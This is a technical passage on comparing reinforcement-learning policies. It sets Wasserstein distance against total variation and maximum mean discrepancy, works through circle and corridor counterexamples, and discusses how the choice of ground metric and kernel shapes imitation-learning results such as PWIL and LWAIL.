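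For W1, whether the remark is correct depends on what "almost the same" means, and the version for policies is harder to read charitably. In probability theory, "almost everywhere" means everywhere except on a set of probability zero. The remark is correct if W1 is exactly zero, because the optimal transport plan then moves nothing, the visitation distributions coincide, and the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities in almost every state they visit. However, the remark is about small, nonzero distances.

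### The distance between A_n and B_n

For the circle example, let the ground distance between (s, a) and (s′, a′) be the length of the shorter arc from s to s′, plus 1 if the actions differ. The distance between any two pairs is then at most 1.5.

We can turn A_n's visitation distribution into B_n's by leaving every state alone and changing every action, which moves all the weight a distance of 1. Moving weight between neighbouring arcs takes a much shorter distance, because B_n takes the same action on each arc as A_n takes on the arcs next to it. We cut each arc in the middle and slide its left half to the left and its right half to the right, each by 1/(4n), half the length of an arc. Each piece lands on the near half of a neighbouring arc, where B_n takes the action that the piece already has. Together the pieces cover B_n's distribution exactly once. All the weight moves by 1/(4n), so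 W1 is at most 1/(4n).

For the lower bound, let t(s) be the distance from s to the nearest switching point. The reward is t(s) for the action A_n takes at s, and −t(s) for the action B_n takes. Followed around the circle for action 1 alone, this is a triangular wave with slope 1 or −1 throughout. It peaks at 1/(4n) in the middle of each arc where A_n takes action 1, crosses zero at the switching points, and reaches −1/(4n) in the middle of the arcs in between. The rewards for different actions never differ by more than 1/(2n), well within the 1 that the ground metric allows. The average of t(s) is 1/(8n), so A_n earns 1/(8n), B_n earns −1/(8n), and the difference is 1/(4n). The two bounds agree:

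W1(A_n, B_n) = 1/(4n)

At n = 100 the distance is 0.0025, even though the policies take opposite actions in every state and the TV between them is 1. The remark is therefore false as a general claim.

W1 is also 0.0025 for a pair of policies that really are nearly the same. One always takes action 0. The other takes action 1 with probability 0.0025 in every state, and action 0 otherwise. The optimal transport plan changes the action for 0.0025 of the weight, moving it a distance of 1, so W1 is 0.0025. These policies disagree about once in 400 decisions, while A₁₀₀ and B₁₀₀ disagree every time, so W1 alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

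### Weak convergence

Small values of W1 correspond to a weaker kind of closeness. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to a limit if the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges to its value under the limit. The rate can depend on the function, whereas convergence in TV requires the expected values of all functions between 0 and 1 to converge at a common rate. On the circle, any fixed continuous reward is nearly constant across neighboring arcs once n is large, so it barely distinguishes A_n from B_n. But for every n, some reward that depends on n separates them completely.

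Both sequences have the same weak limit, the visitation distribution of the policy C that tosses a fair coin in every state. C's distribution is the average of A_n's and B_n's, so the difference between A_n and C is half the difference between A_n and B_n. This gives W1(A_n, C) = 1/(8n), while the TV between A_n and C stays at 1/2. A_n never randomises, but its visitation distribution converges in W1 to that of a policy that always does.

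Control theorists use this effect. *Reconciling Discrete-Time Mixed Policies and Continuous-Time Relaxed Controls in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the chattering lemma, by which a sequence of non-random controls can approximate any randomised control in a similar weak sense. The best achievable cost is therefore the same with or without randomisation.

According to Gibbs and Su, convergence in W1 always implies weak convergence, and the two are equivalent when the ground distance is bounded, as it is on the circle. They also point out that on an infinite set W1 can go to zero while TV stays at 1. Madras and Sezer (2010), in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence*, give an example similar to the circle one, in which the distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with density 1 + sin(2πnx) approaches the uniform distribution in W1 but not in TV as n grows. A short calculation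 gives a W1 of 1/(2πn) and a TV of 1/π, or about 0.32, for every n.

When distances are unbounded, TV can also converge to 0 while W1 does not. In another of Madras and Sezer's examples, a distribution puts probability 1/n on the point n and the rest on 0. Its TV from the distribution that puts everything on 0 is 1/n, which goes to 0 as n grows, but W1 stays at 1 because a mass of 1/n must move a distance of n. A policy that very rarely visits states very far from the expert's can therefore be close to the expert in TV but not in W1.

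### Comparing the policies state by state

The transport plan between A_n and B_n keeps the average distance small by moving weight from one state to another. In *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching*, Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty when inferring an unknown quantity from a measurement. The measurement corresponds to the state, the unknown quantity to the action, and their joint distribution to a visitation distribution. They show that W1 between two such joint distributions is at most the average, over measurements, of W1 between the conditional distributions. Earlier work had claimed that these two quantities are equal.

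Their counterexample translates into a pair of policies. Each policy visits two states, a distance 1 apart, equally often. One policy takes action a in the first state and action b in the second, and the other does the reverse. If the two actions are a distance k apart, the average distance between the policies' actions is also k. But exchanging the states and leaving the actions alone also turns one visitation distribution into the other, so W1 is 1 as long as k is at least 1. With k = 1,000, W1 understates the average difference in action by a factor of a thousand.

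Their remedy is to allow only plans that leave the state unchanged. The minimum transport cost is then the average over states of the W1 distance between the two action distributions. This conditional distance is 1 for every n in the case of A_n and B_n, where changing the action has a transport cost of 1. The conditional distance is also an integral probability metric. Apart from technical conditions, its reward class contains every bounded reward that is 1-Lipschitz in the action within each state, however the reward varies between states.

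A version of the remark does hold for this class, since a small conditional distance means the two policies choose nearby actions in most states. But the definition requires both policies to have the same distribution over states. That is true on the circle, where actions do not affect the next state, but not in most decision processes. The class also includes rewards that jump between neighbouring states, which the Lipschitz condition was meant to exclude.

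### Finite spaces with separated points

The remark can also be rescued by restricting the problem instead of changing the distance. Suppose there are finitely many state-action pairs and no two are closer than m. Take the reward that achieves the TV between the two policies, which is 1 on some pairs and 0 on the rest, and multiply it by m. The result changes by at most m between any two pairs, so it is 1-Lipschitz, and it separates the policies by m · TV. Therefore

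TV(ν_π, ν_π′) ≤ W1(π, π′) / m

Gibbs and Su prove the same inequality from the transport side of the theorem. Any weight that moves must travel a distance of at least m, and the amount of weight moved must be at least TV. On a fixed finite set, weak convergence and convergence in TV are therefore equivalent, as *A quantitative Heppes Theorem and multivariate Bernoulli distributions* (2022) also concludes.

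A small TV between visitation distributions in turn limits how much the policies disagree. Let μ and μ′ be their distributions over states. The average disagreement, over the states that π visits, is

Σ_s μ(s) · TV(π(·|s), π′(·|s)) = ½ Σ_{s,a} |μ(s)π(a|s) − μ(s)π′(a|s)|

Inside the absolute value, subtract and add μ′(s)π′(a|s), which is ν_π′(s,a). The triangle inequality then splits the sum into two parts:

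½ Σ_{s,a} |ν_π(s,a) − ν_π′(s,a)| + ½ Σ_{s,a} |μ′(s) − μ(s)| π′(a|s)

The left part is TV(ν_π, ν_π′). In the right part, the probabilities π′(a|s) sum to one in each state, which leaves TV(μ, μ′). This is no larger than TV(ν_π, ν_π′), because any event about states is also an event about state-action pairs. The average disagreement is therefore at most 2 · TV(ν_π, ν_π′), and so at most 2 · W1/m.

The cart illustrates both steps. Suppose the ground distance increases by 1 if the stations differ and by 1 if the actions differ, so that m = 1. At γ = 0.8, the optimal transport plan between π₁ and π₂ moves 0.3125 of the weight a distance of 1, so W1 and TV are both 0.3125. The bound on average disagreement is 0.625. The actual average disagreement is 0.25, because the crossing probabilities differ by 0.25 at each station.

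Finiteness helps little if m, the smallest distance between points, is tiny, because the bound is TV ≤ W1/m. Suppose the circle is replaced by 200 equally spaced points, 0.005 apart. Two policies each alternate between two actions from point to point, and they take opposite actions at every point. Each bit of weight can move to a neighbouring point, so W1 is 0.005. The bound allows a TV of 0.005/0.005 = 1, which is the true value because the policies never agree. A robot's joint angles, recorded to six decimal places, also form a finite set. But if m is 0.000001, a W1 of 0.0025 gives only TV ≤ 2,500, which is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1.

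Chen and colleagues write expected reward as a sum over state-action pairs, which suits a finite space. In a finite space, the remark is true in the limit as W1 goes to zero. However, they motivate their use of reward classes with large problems that often have infinitely many states, and in that case such an m may not exist.

### Policies that change gradually

Another way to rescue the remark is to rule out policies that switch too quickly. Return to the circle, with its uniform distribution over states, and suppose that the probability of each action under either policy is K-Lipschitz in the state. That is, moving a distance t along the circle changes the probability by at most Kt. Then

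average disagreement ≤ √(max(1, K) · W1)

For the proof, let g(s) = π(1|s) − π′(1|s). With two actions, |g(s)| is the TV between the policies' action probabilities at s, so the average disagreement is ∫ |g(s)| ds. Now use g itself to build a reward. Put c = 1/max(1, K), and let

r(s, 1) = c g(s)/2 and r(s, 0) = −c g(s)/2

This reward is 1-Lipschitz. For a fixed action, g changes by at most 2K per unit of arc, so r changes by at most cK, which is no more than 1. Between different actions, r differs by at most c, because g lies between −1 and 1, and the ground metric allows at least 1. The difference in expected reward is

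J(π; r) − J(π′; r) = ∫ g(s) [r(s, 1) − r(s, 0)] ds = c ∫ g(s)² ds

W1 is at least c times the average squared disagreement. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so W1 is also at least c times the square of the average disagreement. Rearranging gives the bound.

For a W1 of 0.0025, the average disagreement is at most 0.05 if K is 1 or less. If K is 4, which lets a policy go from never taking an action to always taking it over a quarter of the circle, the limit is 0.1. If K is 400 or more, the bound is at least 1 and gives no information. A_n and B_n do not satisfy the condition for any K, because their probabilities jump. The same is true of every deterministic policy on the circle that uses both actions.

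Smoothing the jumps is enough only if K also stays fixed as n grows. Suppose one policy takes action 1 with probability ½ + ½ sin(2πns) and the other with probability ½ − ½ sin(2πns). Then K = πn and W1 = 2/(π²n), which goes to 0 as n grows, but the average disagreement is 2/π (about 0.64) for every n. The bound gives √(2/π) (about 0.80), which is only about 25% above the actual disagreement.

The square root is also necessary. Shrinking the waves in the last example by a factor of πn makes K equal to 1 for every n. The average disagreement is then about 0.20/n and W1 is about 0.065/n². The disagreement shrinks only as fast as the square root of W1, so making it ten times smaller requires a W1 a hundred times smaller.

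Other results also use smoothness to derive a bound on TV from a bound on W1. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) cites a result that when the same sufficiently smooth noise is added to two distributions, the TV between the blurred distributions is bounded in terms of the W1 between the originals. Madras and Sezer instead use the randomness in a Markov chain's next step. When two copies of a chain are close but not equal, one more step can often bring them to exactly the same point. In one of their examples, the TV after n steps is at most a constant times a power of the W1 after n − 1 steps, with an exponent less than one.

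The condition is hard to meet in imitation learning because it applies to both policies. A designer can limit how sharply the learner's action probabilities change, but the expert may have good reason to switch abruptly, as a driver does when braking for a red light. Outside the circle setting, the two policies may also visit different states, which a proof would have to account for.

### The difference in reward that W1 always limits

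W1 does give one guarantee without any condition on the space or the policies. Suppose a reward r changes by at most L · d(x, y) between any two pairs. Then r/L is 1-Lipschitz, so

|J(π; r) − J(π′; r)| ≤ L · W1(π, π′)

For A₁₀₀ and B₁₀₀, the limit is 0.0025L. If the reward changes gently, with L = 1, the choice between the two policies hardly matters, even though they disagree in every state. The difference can reach half a unit only if L is at least 200, steep enough for the reward to change by a whole unit over the length of a single arc. If the reward jumps, like a penalty that applies the moment a car touches the kerb, no L is large enough and W1 by itself gives no bound.

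## The ground metric: how distances between states and actions are chosen

Both factors in the bound L · W1, the reward's steepness L and the distance W1, depend on the ground metric. Doubling every ground distance halves L and doubles W1, so the bound stays the same. Rescaling a single coordinate, however, can change which policies count as close.

On the circle, the ground distance was the arc length plus 1 if the actions differ. Suppose the circle is a track one metre round, and someone switches the position readings from metres to millimetres. Moving one millimetre along the track now adds 1 to the distance, as much as changing the action does. A₁₀₀ and B₁₀₀ switch actions every 5 millimetres, so for most of the weight, changing the action is now a shorter move, with a distance of 1, than sliding to the next arc. Only the weight within half a millimetre of a switching point, a fifth of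 the total, still slides across, over an average distance of 0.5. W1 is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, up from 0.0025.

Two policies that disagree at random in 1% of their decisions have a W1 of 0.01 in either unit. A₁₀₀ and B₁₀₀ are closer together than this pair in metres, but 90 times further apart in millimetres. The policies are the same in both cases, but measuring in millimetres lets a 1-Lipschitz reward change by a whole unit over a millimetre of track, which is steep enough to follow most of the switching.

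A reward is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two state-action pairs differ by at most the distance between them, so the reward class is undefined until those distances are chosen. The class also determines the metric. For a fixed state-action pair x, the reward −d(x, ·) is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality, and it falls by exactly d(x, y) between x and another pair y. So d(x, y) is the largest difference in reward that the class allows between x and y. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) calls the ground cost "a modelling choice, not a numerical detail" and lists a badly chosen one among the reasons optimal transport methods fail.

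### Two sides of a thin wall

Two ten-cell corridors run side by side, separated by a thin wall and connected only at one end. Neighbouring cells are one metre apart. At the other end, let Q be the last cell of the east corridor and P the cell directly across the wall from it. P and Q are one metre apart in a straight line, but the shortest walk between them takes 9 + 1 + 9 = 19 steps.

The expert starts at the far end, walks to Q and stays there. In the long-run average, all its weight is on Q, so W1 for any learner is simply the average distance from Q to the place where the learner stops. (Everyone's final action is to stay, so actions add nothing.)

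| Learner | W1, straight line | W1, shortest walk |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at P, across the wall from the expert | 1 | 19 |
| Stops in the expert's corridor, five cells short of Q | 5 | 5 |
| Tosses a coin at the start, then stops at P or Q | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The learner that stops five cells short comes last by the straight-line metric and first by the walking metric. Which ranking is better depends on the task. If the expert went to Q to relay a radio signal that passes through the wall, P is nearly as good a place to stand. If the expert went there to collect a parcel, the learner at P has the furthest to walk.

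The walking metric is more cautious than the straight-line metric. Each step covers one metre, so the walking distance is never shorter than the straight-line distance, and every reward that is 1-Lipschitz under the straight-line metric is also 1-Lipschitz under the walking metric. A small W1 under the walking metric therefore guarantees a small difference in expected reward for more reward functions, but the learner may have to remove differences that don't matter for the task.

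### Measuring in units of the expert's variation

Xiao and colleagues used the plain Euclidean distance between state-action vectors on all nine of their control tasks. Their training procedure compares learner pairs x with expert pairs y, and penalises the reward whenever r(y) − r(x) exceeds d(x, y). Because the metric appears explicitly in this penalty, it could be replaced with another. On a simulated robot, the Euclidean distance combines positions, joint angles and speeds as if they shared a unit, which is the same problem as with the track in millimetres.

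*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) uses a standardised Euclidean distance, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the expert's demonstrations. The distance is therefore the same whether angles are recorded in radians or degrees. If the standard deviation is 0.01 radians for the expert's torso angle and 1 metre per second for its speed, an error of 0.1 radians counts as ten units and an error of 1 metre per second counts as one. Using this metric amounts to assuming that reward changes fastest along the coordinates where the expert varies least. That is sensible if the expert holds its torso steady on purpose, but less so if the angle hardly varies for some other reason.

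PWIL computes its reward from a transport plan instead of training a reward network. At the start of an episode, every expert state-action pair has the same capacity to receive weight. When the learner visits a pair, the algorithm sends that pair's weight to the nearest expert pairs with capacity left and gives a reward that shrinks exponentially with the transport cost. This greedy plan doesn't account for later visits, so its total cost is an upper bound on W1. In a three-state illustration, the greedy total is 7 and the optimal total is 5, but in the experiments the bound was close to the true distance.

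With one demonstration, PWIL taught a simulated humanoid to run. It scored over 7,000 on a task that other work treated as solved at 5,000, which is the score for standing. When Dadashi and colleagues replaced the standardised distance with the plain Euclidean one and changed nothing else, performance dropped significantly on every task except the one-legged Hopper. This is fairly direct evidence that the scaling matters. They also trained a simulated hand to open a door from images alone, using a distance learned with a network that maps matching moments in different demonstration videos to nearby points.

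### Counting steps

Standardising would not help with the wall, because rescaling the axes leaves P and Q on neighbouring cells. Durugkar, Tec and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar grid world to argue for measuring distance in time. Their time-step metric is the expected number of steps that a policy π takes to get from state s to state g for the first time:

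d(s, g) = 0 if s = g, and otherwise 1 + E[d(s′, g)]

where s′ is the next state under π. It is a quasimetric, meaning that the distance from s to g can differ from the distance back, as it does on either side of a ledge that one can only jump down. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem still holds for quasimetrics. To keep a function 1-Lipschitz, it is enough that its value changes by no more than 1 on average in a single step from any state, and a learner can estimate that from the transitions it observes.

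Durugkar and colleagues apply this to reaching a goal rather than copying an expert. The target distribution puts all its weight on the goal g, which leaves only one possible transport plan, and

W1 = Σ_s ν_π(s) d(s, g)

If transitions are deterministic, the policy that minimises the W1 distance is provably the optimal one, which reaches the goal in the fewest steps. On several simulated robotics tasks, adding a reward derived from W1 sped up learning about as much as adding one based on the true distance to the goal.

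The number of steps between two states depends on the policy. The learner that stops at P never reaches Q, so its time-step distance is infinite. A walker that moves to a random neighbouring cell at each step needs 361 steps on average from P, and 165 from the cell five short of Q. The table above uses the length of the shortest walk, which *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) calls the optimal temporal distance. The same paper notes that methods that estimate distances directly from recorded data often learn the distance for the policy that collected the data. With data from the random walker, P would still be farther from Q than the nearer cell is, but the ratio between their distances would fall from 3.8 to 2.2.

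A metric on states also reflects actions only through their effect on where the agent goes. On the circle, actions have no such effect, so A_n and B_n visit the same states equally often, and their distance is zero under any metric on states alone.

### Learning the metric from the dynamics

Most methods that train a reward network against W1 keep the network 1-Lipschitz by limiting its gradient. Yang and colleagues point out that this ties the ground metric to the Euclidean distance between the network's inputs. Their method, Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning (LWAIL), keeps the Euclidean distance but changes the inputs. It first learns an embedding φ that turns each state into a vector, then measures the distance between two states s and s′ as the length of φ(s) − φ(s′).

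The embedding comes from a function V(s, s₊, z), which estimates the discounted number of visits to state s₊ by an agent that starts at s and heads for z. The network has to express this number as a product,

V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

so everything it uses about the starting state has to pass through φ(s). If two states have nearly the same φ, agents that leave them for the same destination have nearly the same predicted visits. P and Q should therefore be far apart. Training φ took 10,000 pairs of consecutive states from random movement, 1% of the amount of data the learner later collected for itself.

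Yang and colleagues tested LWAIL on four simulated locomotion tasks, giving it the states but not the actions from one expert trajectory. In the scores below, 100 matches a reference expert. Among the methods they compared with LWAIL, DIFO, which uses a diffusion model as its discriminator, had the best average score.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
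| LWAIL | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| LWAIL without the embedding | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |
| DIFO | 98.5 | 78.6 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| PWIL | 78.9 | 20.8 | 84.0 | 105.6 | 72.3 |

The embedding makes almost no difference on Hopper, the task where PWIL also did not need its scaling, but it makes a large difference on Walker2D and Ant. It matters most in mazes. On a medium-sized maze, LWAIL scored 144.6 with the embedding and 117.9 without it. With a little noise added to the starting state, it scored 143.4 with the embedding and −17.0 without it. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the embedding raised the score from 0.03 to 34.8, although SMODICE, an older method that does not use W1, scored 44.4.

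A metric that improves one method can make another worse. When Yang and colleagues used their embedding in WDAIL, another Wasserstein method, WDAIL's average on the locomotion tasks fell from 89.9 to 53.0. Other learned embeddings also helped LWAIL, but less than theirs did. One of these, from *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2023), is trained on whether one state can follow another, and it raised LWAIL's average to 87.2. That paper also reports that the Euclidean distance failed in its own tests.

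Simple metrics remain competitive when the rest of the method is strong. *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) matches short stretches of the learner's movement to stretches of the expert's, using a Euclidean or cosine distance on states normalised with the expert's data. On each of four locomotion tasks, a version of FOCUS had a higher average return than the baselines PWIL and LWAIL after the same amount of interaction. On the hardest task, a humanoid with 152 muscles, FOCUS came close to the expert while PWIL and LWAIL stayed far below. But FOCUS also differentiates through the physics simulator, which the other two can't do, and that is probably the main reason for the gap. Its Euclidean and cosine versions also use different reward formulas, so the experiment doesn't settle which distance is better.

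### Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation metric treats two states as close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, introduced it as a way to merge similar states and shrink a large problem. Up to a choice of weights, the definition is

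d(s, s′) = max_a [ |r(s,a) − r(s′,a)| + γ W1_d(P(·|s,a), P(·|s′,a)) ]

Here W1_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states, with d itself as the ground metric, so d appears on both sides of the equation. If we start from d = 0 and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, the error shrinks by a factor of γ each time, so exactly one d satisfies the equation, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states.

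Under this metric the optimal value function V\*, the discounted reward that the best policy earns from each state, is always 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the values of any two states differ by at most the distance between them. Ferns and colleagues prove this by computing V\* and d together in rounds, starting both from zero. Suppose that after n rounds the current values are 1-Lipschitz under the current distance. Then for any action, the expected value of the next state differs between s and s′ by at most W1_d. The next round's distance is the largest result, over all actions, of adding the difference in immediate reward to γ times W1_d, so the next round's values differ by at most that distance.

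In the corridors, suppose the reward is 1 for each step at Q and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Comparing Q with any other cell under the action "stay" gives d = 1 + 0.9d, so d = 10. The optimal values are 10 at Q and about 1.35 at P, so they differ by 8.65, which is within the limit. W1 from the expert is 10 for the learner at P, 10 for the one that stops five cells short and 5 for the coin-tosser. This third ranking matches the learners' losses in expected reward, which are 1, 1 and 0.5.

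The ranking is right because the metric already contains the reward, which an imitation learner does not have. If r is zero everywhere, all the distances are zero. Computing the metric exactly also takes a lot of compute, since each round requires solving a transport problem for every action and every pair of states.

When the reward is known, reinforcement learning methods can approximate the bisimulation metric by training a network so that distances between its internal vectors match it. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested five such methods in 370 task configurations with irrelevant noise in the observations, which the metric should in theory ignore. Two baselines that learn no metric, SAC and DeepMDP, did well, and DBC, a widely used metric method, did worst. On one walking task, adding a standard normalisation layer raised DBC's score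 from 24 to 343 out of 1,000. A network trained on the metric alone filtered out some noise, but less than one trained to predict its own next internal state. The theorem about V\* concerns the exact metric, which none of the five methods computes.

### The ground metric as an assumption about the reward

Imitation learning is meant to do without the reward, but choosing a ground metric still makes an assumption about it, because d(x, y) is the most that any reward in the class can differ between x and y. Someone who measures the distance between the corridors in a straight line assumes that being on the wrong side of the wall lowers the reward by at most one unit.

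The usual reply is that every reward class involves such an assumption. Total variation requires only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, while apprenticeship learning requires the reward to be a mixture of known functions. A kernel's bandwidth and a network's size and weight limits also restrict how fast a reward can change. Xiao and colleagues count the ground metric as an advantage because it lets the designer use knowledge about the task.

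The reply shows that some assumption is unavoidable, but not that any particular metric is right. People can check a hand-made metric by taking two situations and asking whether the reward could plausibly differ by more than the distance between them. This is harder with a learned embedding, because the limit on the reward depends on a network's weights and training data.

A designer who can't decide between two metrics can use the larger of the two distances for each pair of points. This maximum is also a metric, and every reward that is 1-Lipschitz under either original metric is 1-Lipschitz under the maximum. For the corridors, the maximum is the walking metric, which puts the learner at P 19 units from the expert even if the task turns out to be relaying a radio signal.

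## Rewards from a reproducing kernel and the maximum mean discrepancy

Finding W1 requires a search over transport plans or 1-Lipschitz rewards. When the rewards come from a kernel instead, there is a formula for the best reward. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two state-action pairs x and y are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 when x = y and falls towards 0 as x and y move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

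A similarity score only counts as a kernel if it is symmetric and positive definite, which means that

Σ_{i,j} c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0

for any pairs x_1, x_2, … and any numbers c_1, c_2, …. This condition lets the sum serve as a squared length. Build a reward by placing a bump of height c_i at each x_i, so that r(x) = Σ_i c_i k(x_i, x), and define its norm ‖r‖ as the square root of the sum above. All rewards of this kind, together with their limits, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of k. "Hilbert space" means that the rewards behave like vectors with an inner product, written ⟨r, r′⟩. "Reproducing" refers to the identity

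r(x) = ⟨r, k(x, ·)⟩

which turns the value of a reward at x into an inner product with the bump at x. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the R-distance for the unit ball of this space, that is, for all rewards with ‖r‖ ≤ 1.

The norm of a reward limits both its size and its steepness. An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so |r(x)| ≤ ‖r‖ √k(x, x). If k(x, x) = 1, as for the Gaussian, every reward in the unit ball lies between −1 and 1. By the same argument, the values of such a reward at x and y differ by at most the length of k(x, ·) − k(y, ·).

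### The closed form and its witness

The expected reward of a policy is an average of inner products, and averaging commutes with the inner product:

J(π; r) = Σ_x ν_π(x) ⟨r, k(x, ·)⟩ = ⟨r, μ_π⟩, where μ_π = Σ_x ν_π(x) k(x, ·)

The function μ_π is the mean embedding of the policy's visitation distribution. Its value at a pair is the average similarity between that pair and the pairs the policy visits. For two policies, J(π; r) − J(π′; r) = ⟨r, μ_π − μ_π′⟩. Among rewards of length at most 1, this is largest when r points in the same direction as μ_π − μ_π′. Therefore

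MMD(π, π′) = ‖μ_π − μ_π′‖, with witness reward r\* = (μ_π − μ_π′) / MMD(π, π′)

Multiplying out the squared length leaves only averages of the kernel:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

where X and X′ are independent draws from ν_π, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from ν_π′. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, prove this for every bounded measurable kernel. The three averages are easy to estimate from recorded pairs, although the estimate has an error that depends on how many there are.

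For the cart, let the similarity of two state-action pairs be 1 if they are the same, 1/2 if they differ only in the station or only in the action, and 1/4 if they differ in both. The value of μ₁ − μ₂ at a pair is the sum of the differences in visits at all pairs, each weighted by its similarity to that pair. At (L, cross) it is 0.0625 − 0.3125/2 + 0.25/4 = −0.03125. Multiplying the value at each pair by the difference in visits there and summing gives MMD² = 0.0742, so the MMD is 0.272.

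| State-action pair | Difference in visits, ν₁ − ν₂ | Witness reward |
|---|---|---|
| L, stay | −0.3125 | −0.574 |
| L, cross | 0.0625 | −0.115 |
| R, stay | 0.25 | 0.401 |
| R, cross | 0 | 0.287 |

A kernel ties the reward for each state-action pair to the rewards for similar pairs. Policy π₁ crosses from L more often than π₂, but the witness gives (L, cross) a negative reward because it resembles (L, stay), which π₂ visits far more often. The witness also gives a positive reward for crossing from R, even though both policies do this equally often.

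### Feature matching

The simplest kernels come from a fixed list of q features. If φ(x) is the vector of features of x and k(x, y) = φ(x)ᵀφ(y), the rewards in the unit ball are the combinations θᵀφ(x) with ‖θ‖ ≤ 1, and the MMD is the length of the difference between the two policies' average features. Kim and Park (2018) point out in *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* that this description fits Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning from 2004, in which the learner tries to match the expert's average features. If the cart's two features are being at R and crossing, the averages for π₁ and π₂ differ by 0.25 and 0.0625, so the MMD is √(0.25² + 0.0625²) = 0.258.

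Chen and colleagues call a class of this kind a "reproducing kernel". In their experiments, they initialise the first two layers of a neural network at random, freeze them, and use their outputs as the features. Training adjusts only the weights θ on the 512 outputs.

With a finite list of features, two policies can disagree in every state and still have distance zero between them. On the circle, take any q features and let h_i(s) = φ_i(s, 1) − φ_i(s, 0). A 1965 theorem of Hobby and Rice guarantees a function that is +1 or −1 everywhere, switches sign at no more than q + 1 points, and averages to zero against every h_i. Let one policy take action 1 where this function is +1 and action 0 elsewhere, and let a second policy take the opposite action in every state. The two policies then have the same average for every feature. With 512 features, such a pair needs at most 513 switches, whatever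 the random weights were.

For example, the distance between A_n and B_n is 0 if the features are the sine and cosine waves that complete fewer than n cycles around the circle, with one set for each action. The pattern q_n, which is +1 where A_n takes action 1 and −1 elsewhere, repeats n times around the circle, so its product with each of these waves averages to zero.

Some familiar kernels have the same defect. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the kernel xᵀy compares only the means of two distributions, and that (1 + xᵀy)² compares only their means and covariances. If the kernel is xᵀy and the steering angle is the only coordinate, the distance between a driver who goes straight and one who swerves left and right by equal amounts is zero.

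### Characteristic kernels and weak convergence

A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only between identical distributions. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is the Laplacian kernel, which decays exponentially with distance. On the circle there is a simple test. Let k be κ(s − s′) when the actions are equal and 0 when they differ, and let κ̂_m be the weight of frequency m in the Fourier series of κ. Adapting a formula of Sriperumbudur and colleagues to two actions gives

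MMD² = Σ_a Σ_m κ̂_m |c_m(a)|²

where c_m(a) is the frequency-m coefficient of the difference in visits with action a. The kernel is characteristic exactly when every κ̂_m is positive. (With states alone, κ̂_0 may be zero, but here it registers how often each policy takes each action overall.) If κ̂_m were zero for some frequency m, a policy that takes action 1 with probability ½ + ½ sin(2πms) would be at distance zero from one that always tosses a fair coin.

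A kernel that is characteristic on the real line can still fail this test on a circle. One example is the triangular kernel for which κ falls linearly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 0.1. On a circle of circumference 1, its weights are zero at frequencies 10, 20, 30 and so on. Policies A₁₀ and B₁₀ differ only at frequencies 10, 30, 50 and so on, so their distance under this kernel is zero.

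W1 on the circle goes to zero exactly when the visitation distributions converge weakly. Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues (2020) show in *Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies* that, on a compact space such as the circle with two actions, MMD with a bounded kernel has the same property if and only if the kernel is continuous and characteristic. *Towards Scalable Topological Regularizers* (2025) also notes that MMD with a characteristic kernel and the Wasserstein distance give the same notion of convergence. With a continuous, characteristic kernel, MMD therefore goes to zero exactly when W1 does, so the contrast that Chen and colleagues draw disappears in the limit.

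An unbounded space needs a stronger condition. An earlier theorem by Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf stated that a continuous characteristic kernel was enough, but the 2020 paper corrects it with a counterexample. The counterexample multiplies a Gaussian kernel by g(x)g(y), where g is zero at one point ξ, positive elsewhere, and shrinks to zero far away. The new kernel is still characteristic. But if an expert stays at ξ and a learner stays at a distant point x, their MMD is g(x), which goes to zero as x moves further away. The corrected theorem covers kernels whose rewards all fade to zero at infinity. Such a kernel must be continuous and separate all finite signed measures, including pairs whose total weights differ. The plain Gaussian kernel meets this condition.

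MMD and W1 still differ on unbounded spaces, because W1 grows without limit as a fixed amount of probability moves farther away. In Madras and Sezer's example, a distribution puts probability 1/n at the point n and the rest at 0, and its W1 distance from a point mass at 0 is 1 for every n. Sriperumbudur and colleagues calculate the example's MMD, which is at most √2/n under a Gaussian kernel.

### Fine detail on the circle

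Convergence to the same limit does not mean convergence at the same speed. The pattern q_n is a square wave, whose Fourier series is

q_n(s) = (4/π) [sin(2πns) + sin(6πns)/3 + sin(10πns)/5 + …]

Putting its coefficients into the formula for MMD gives

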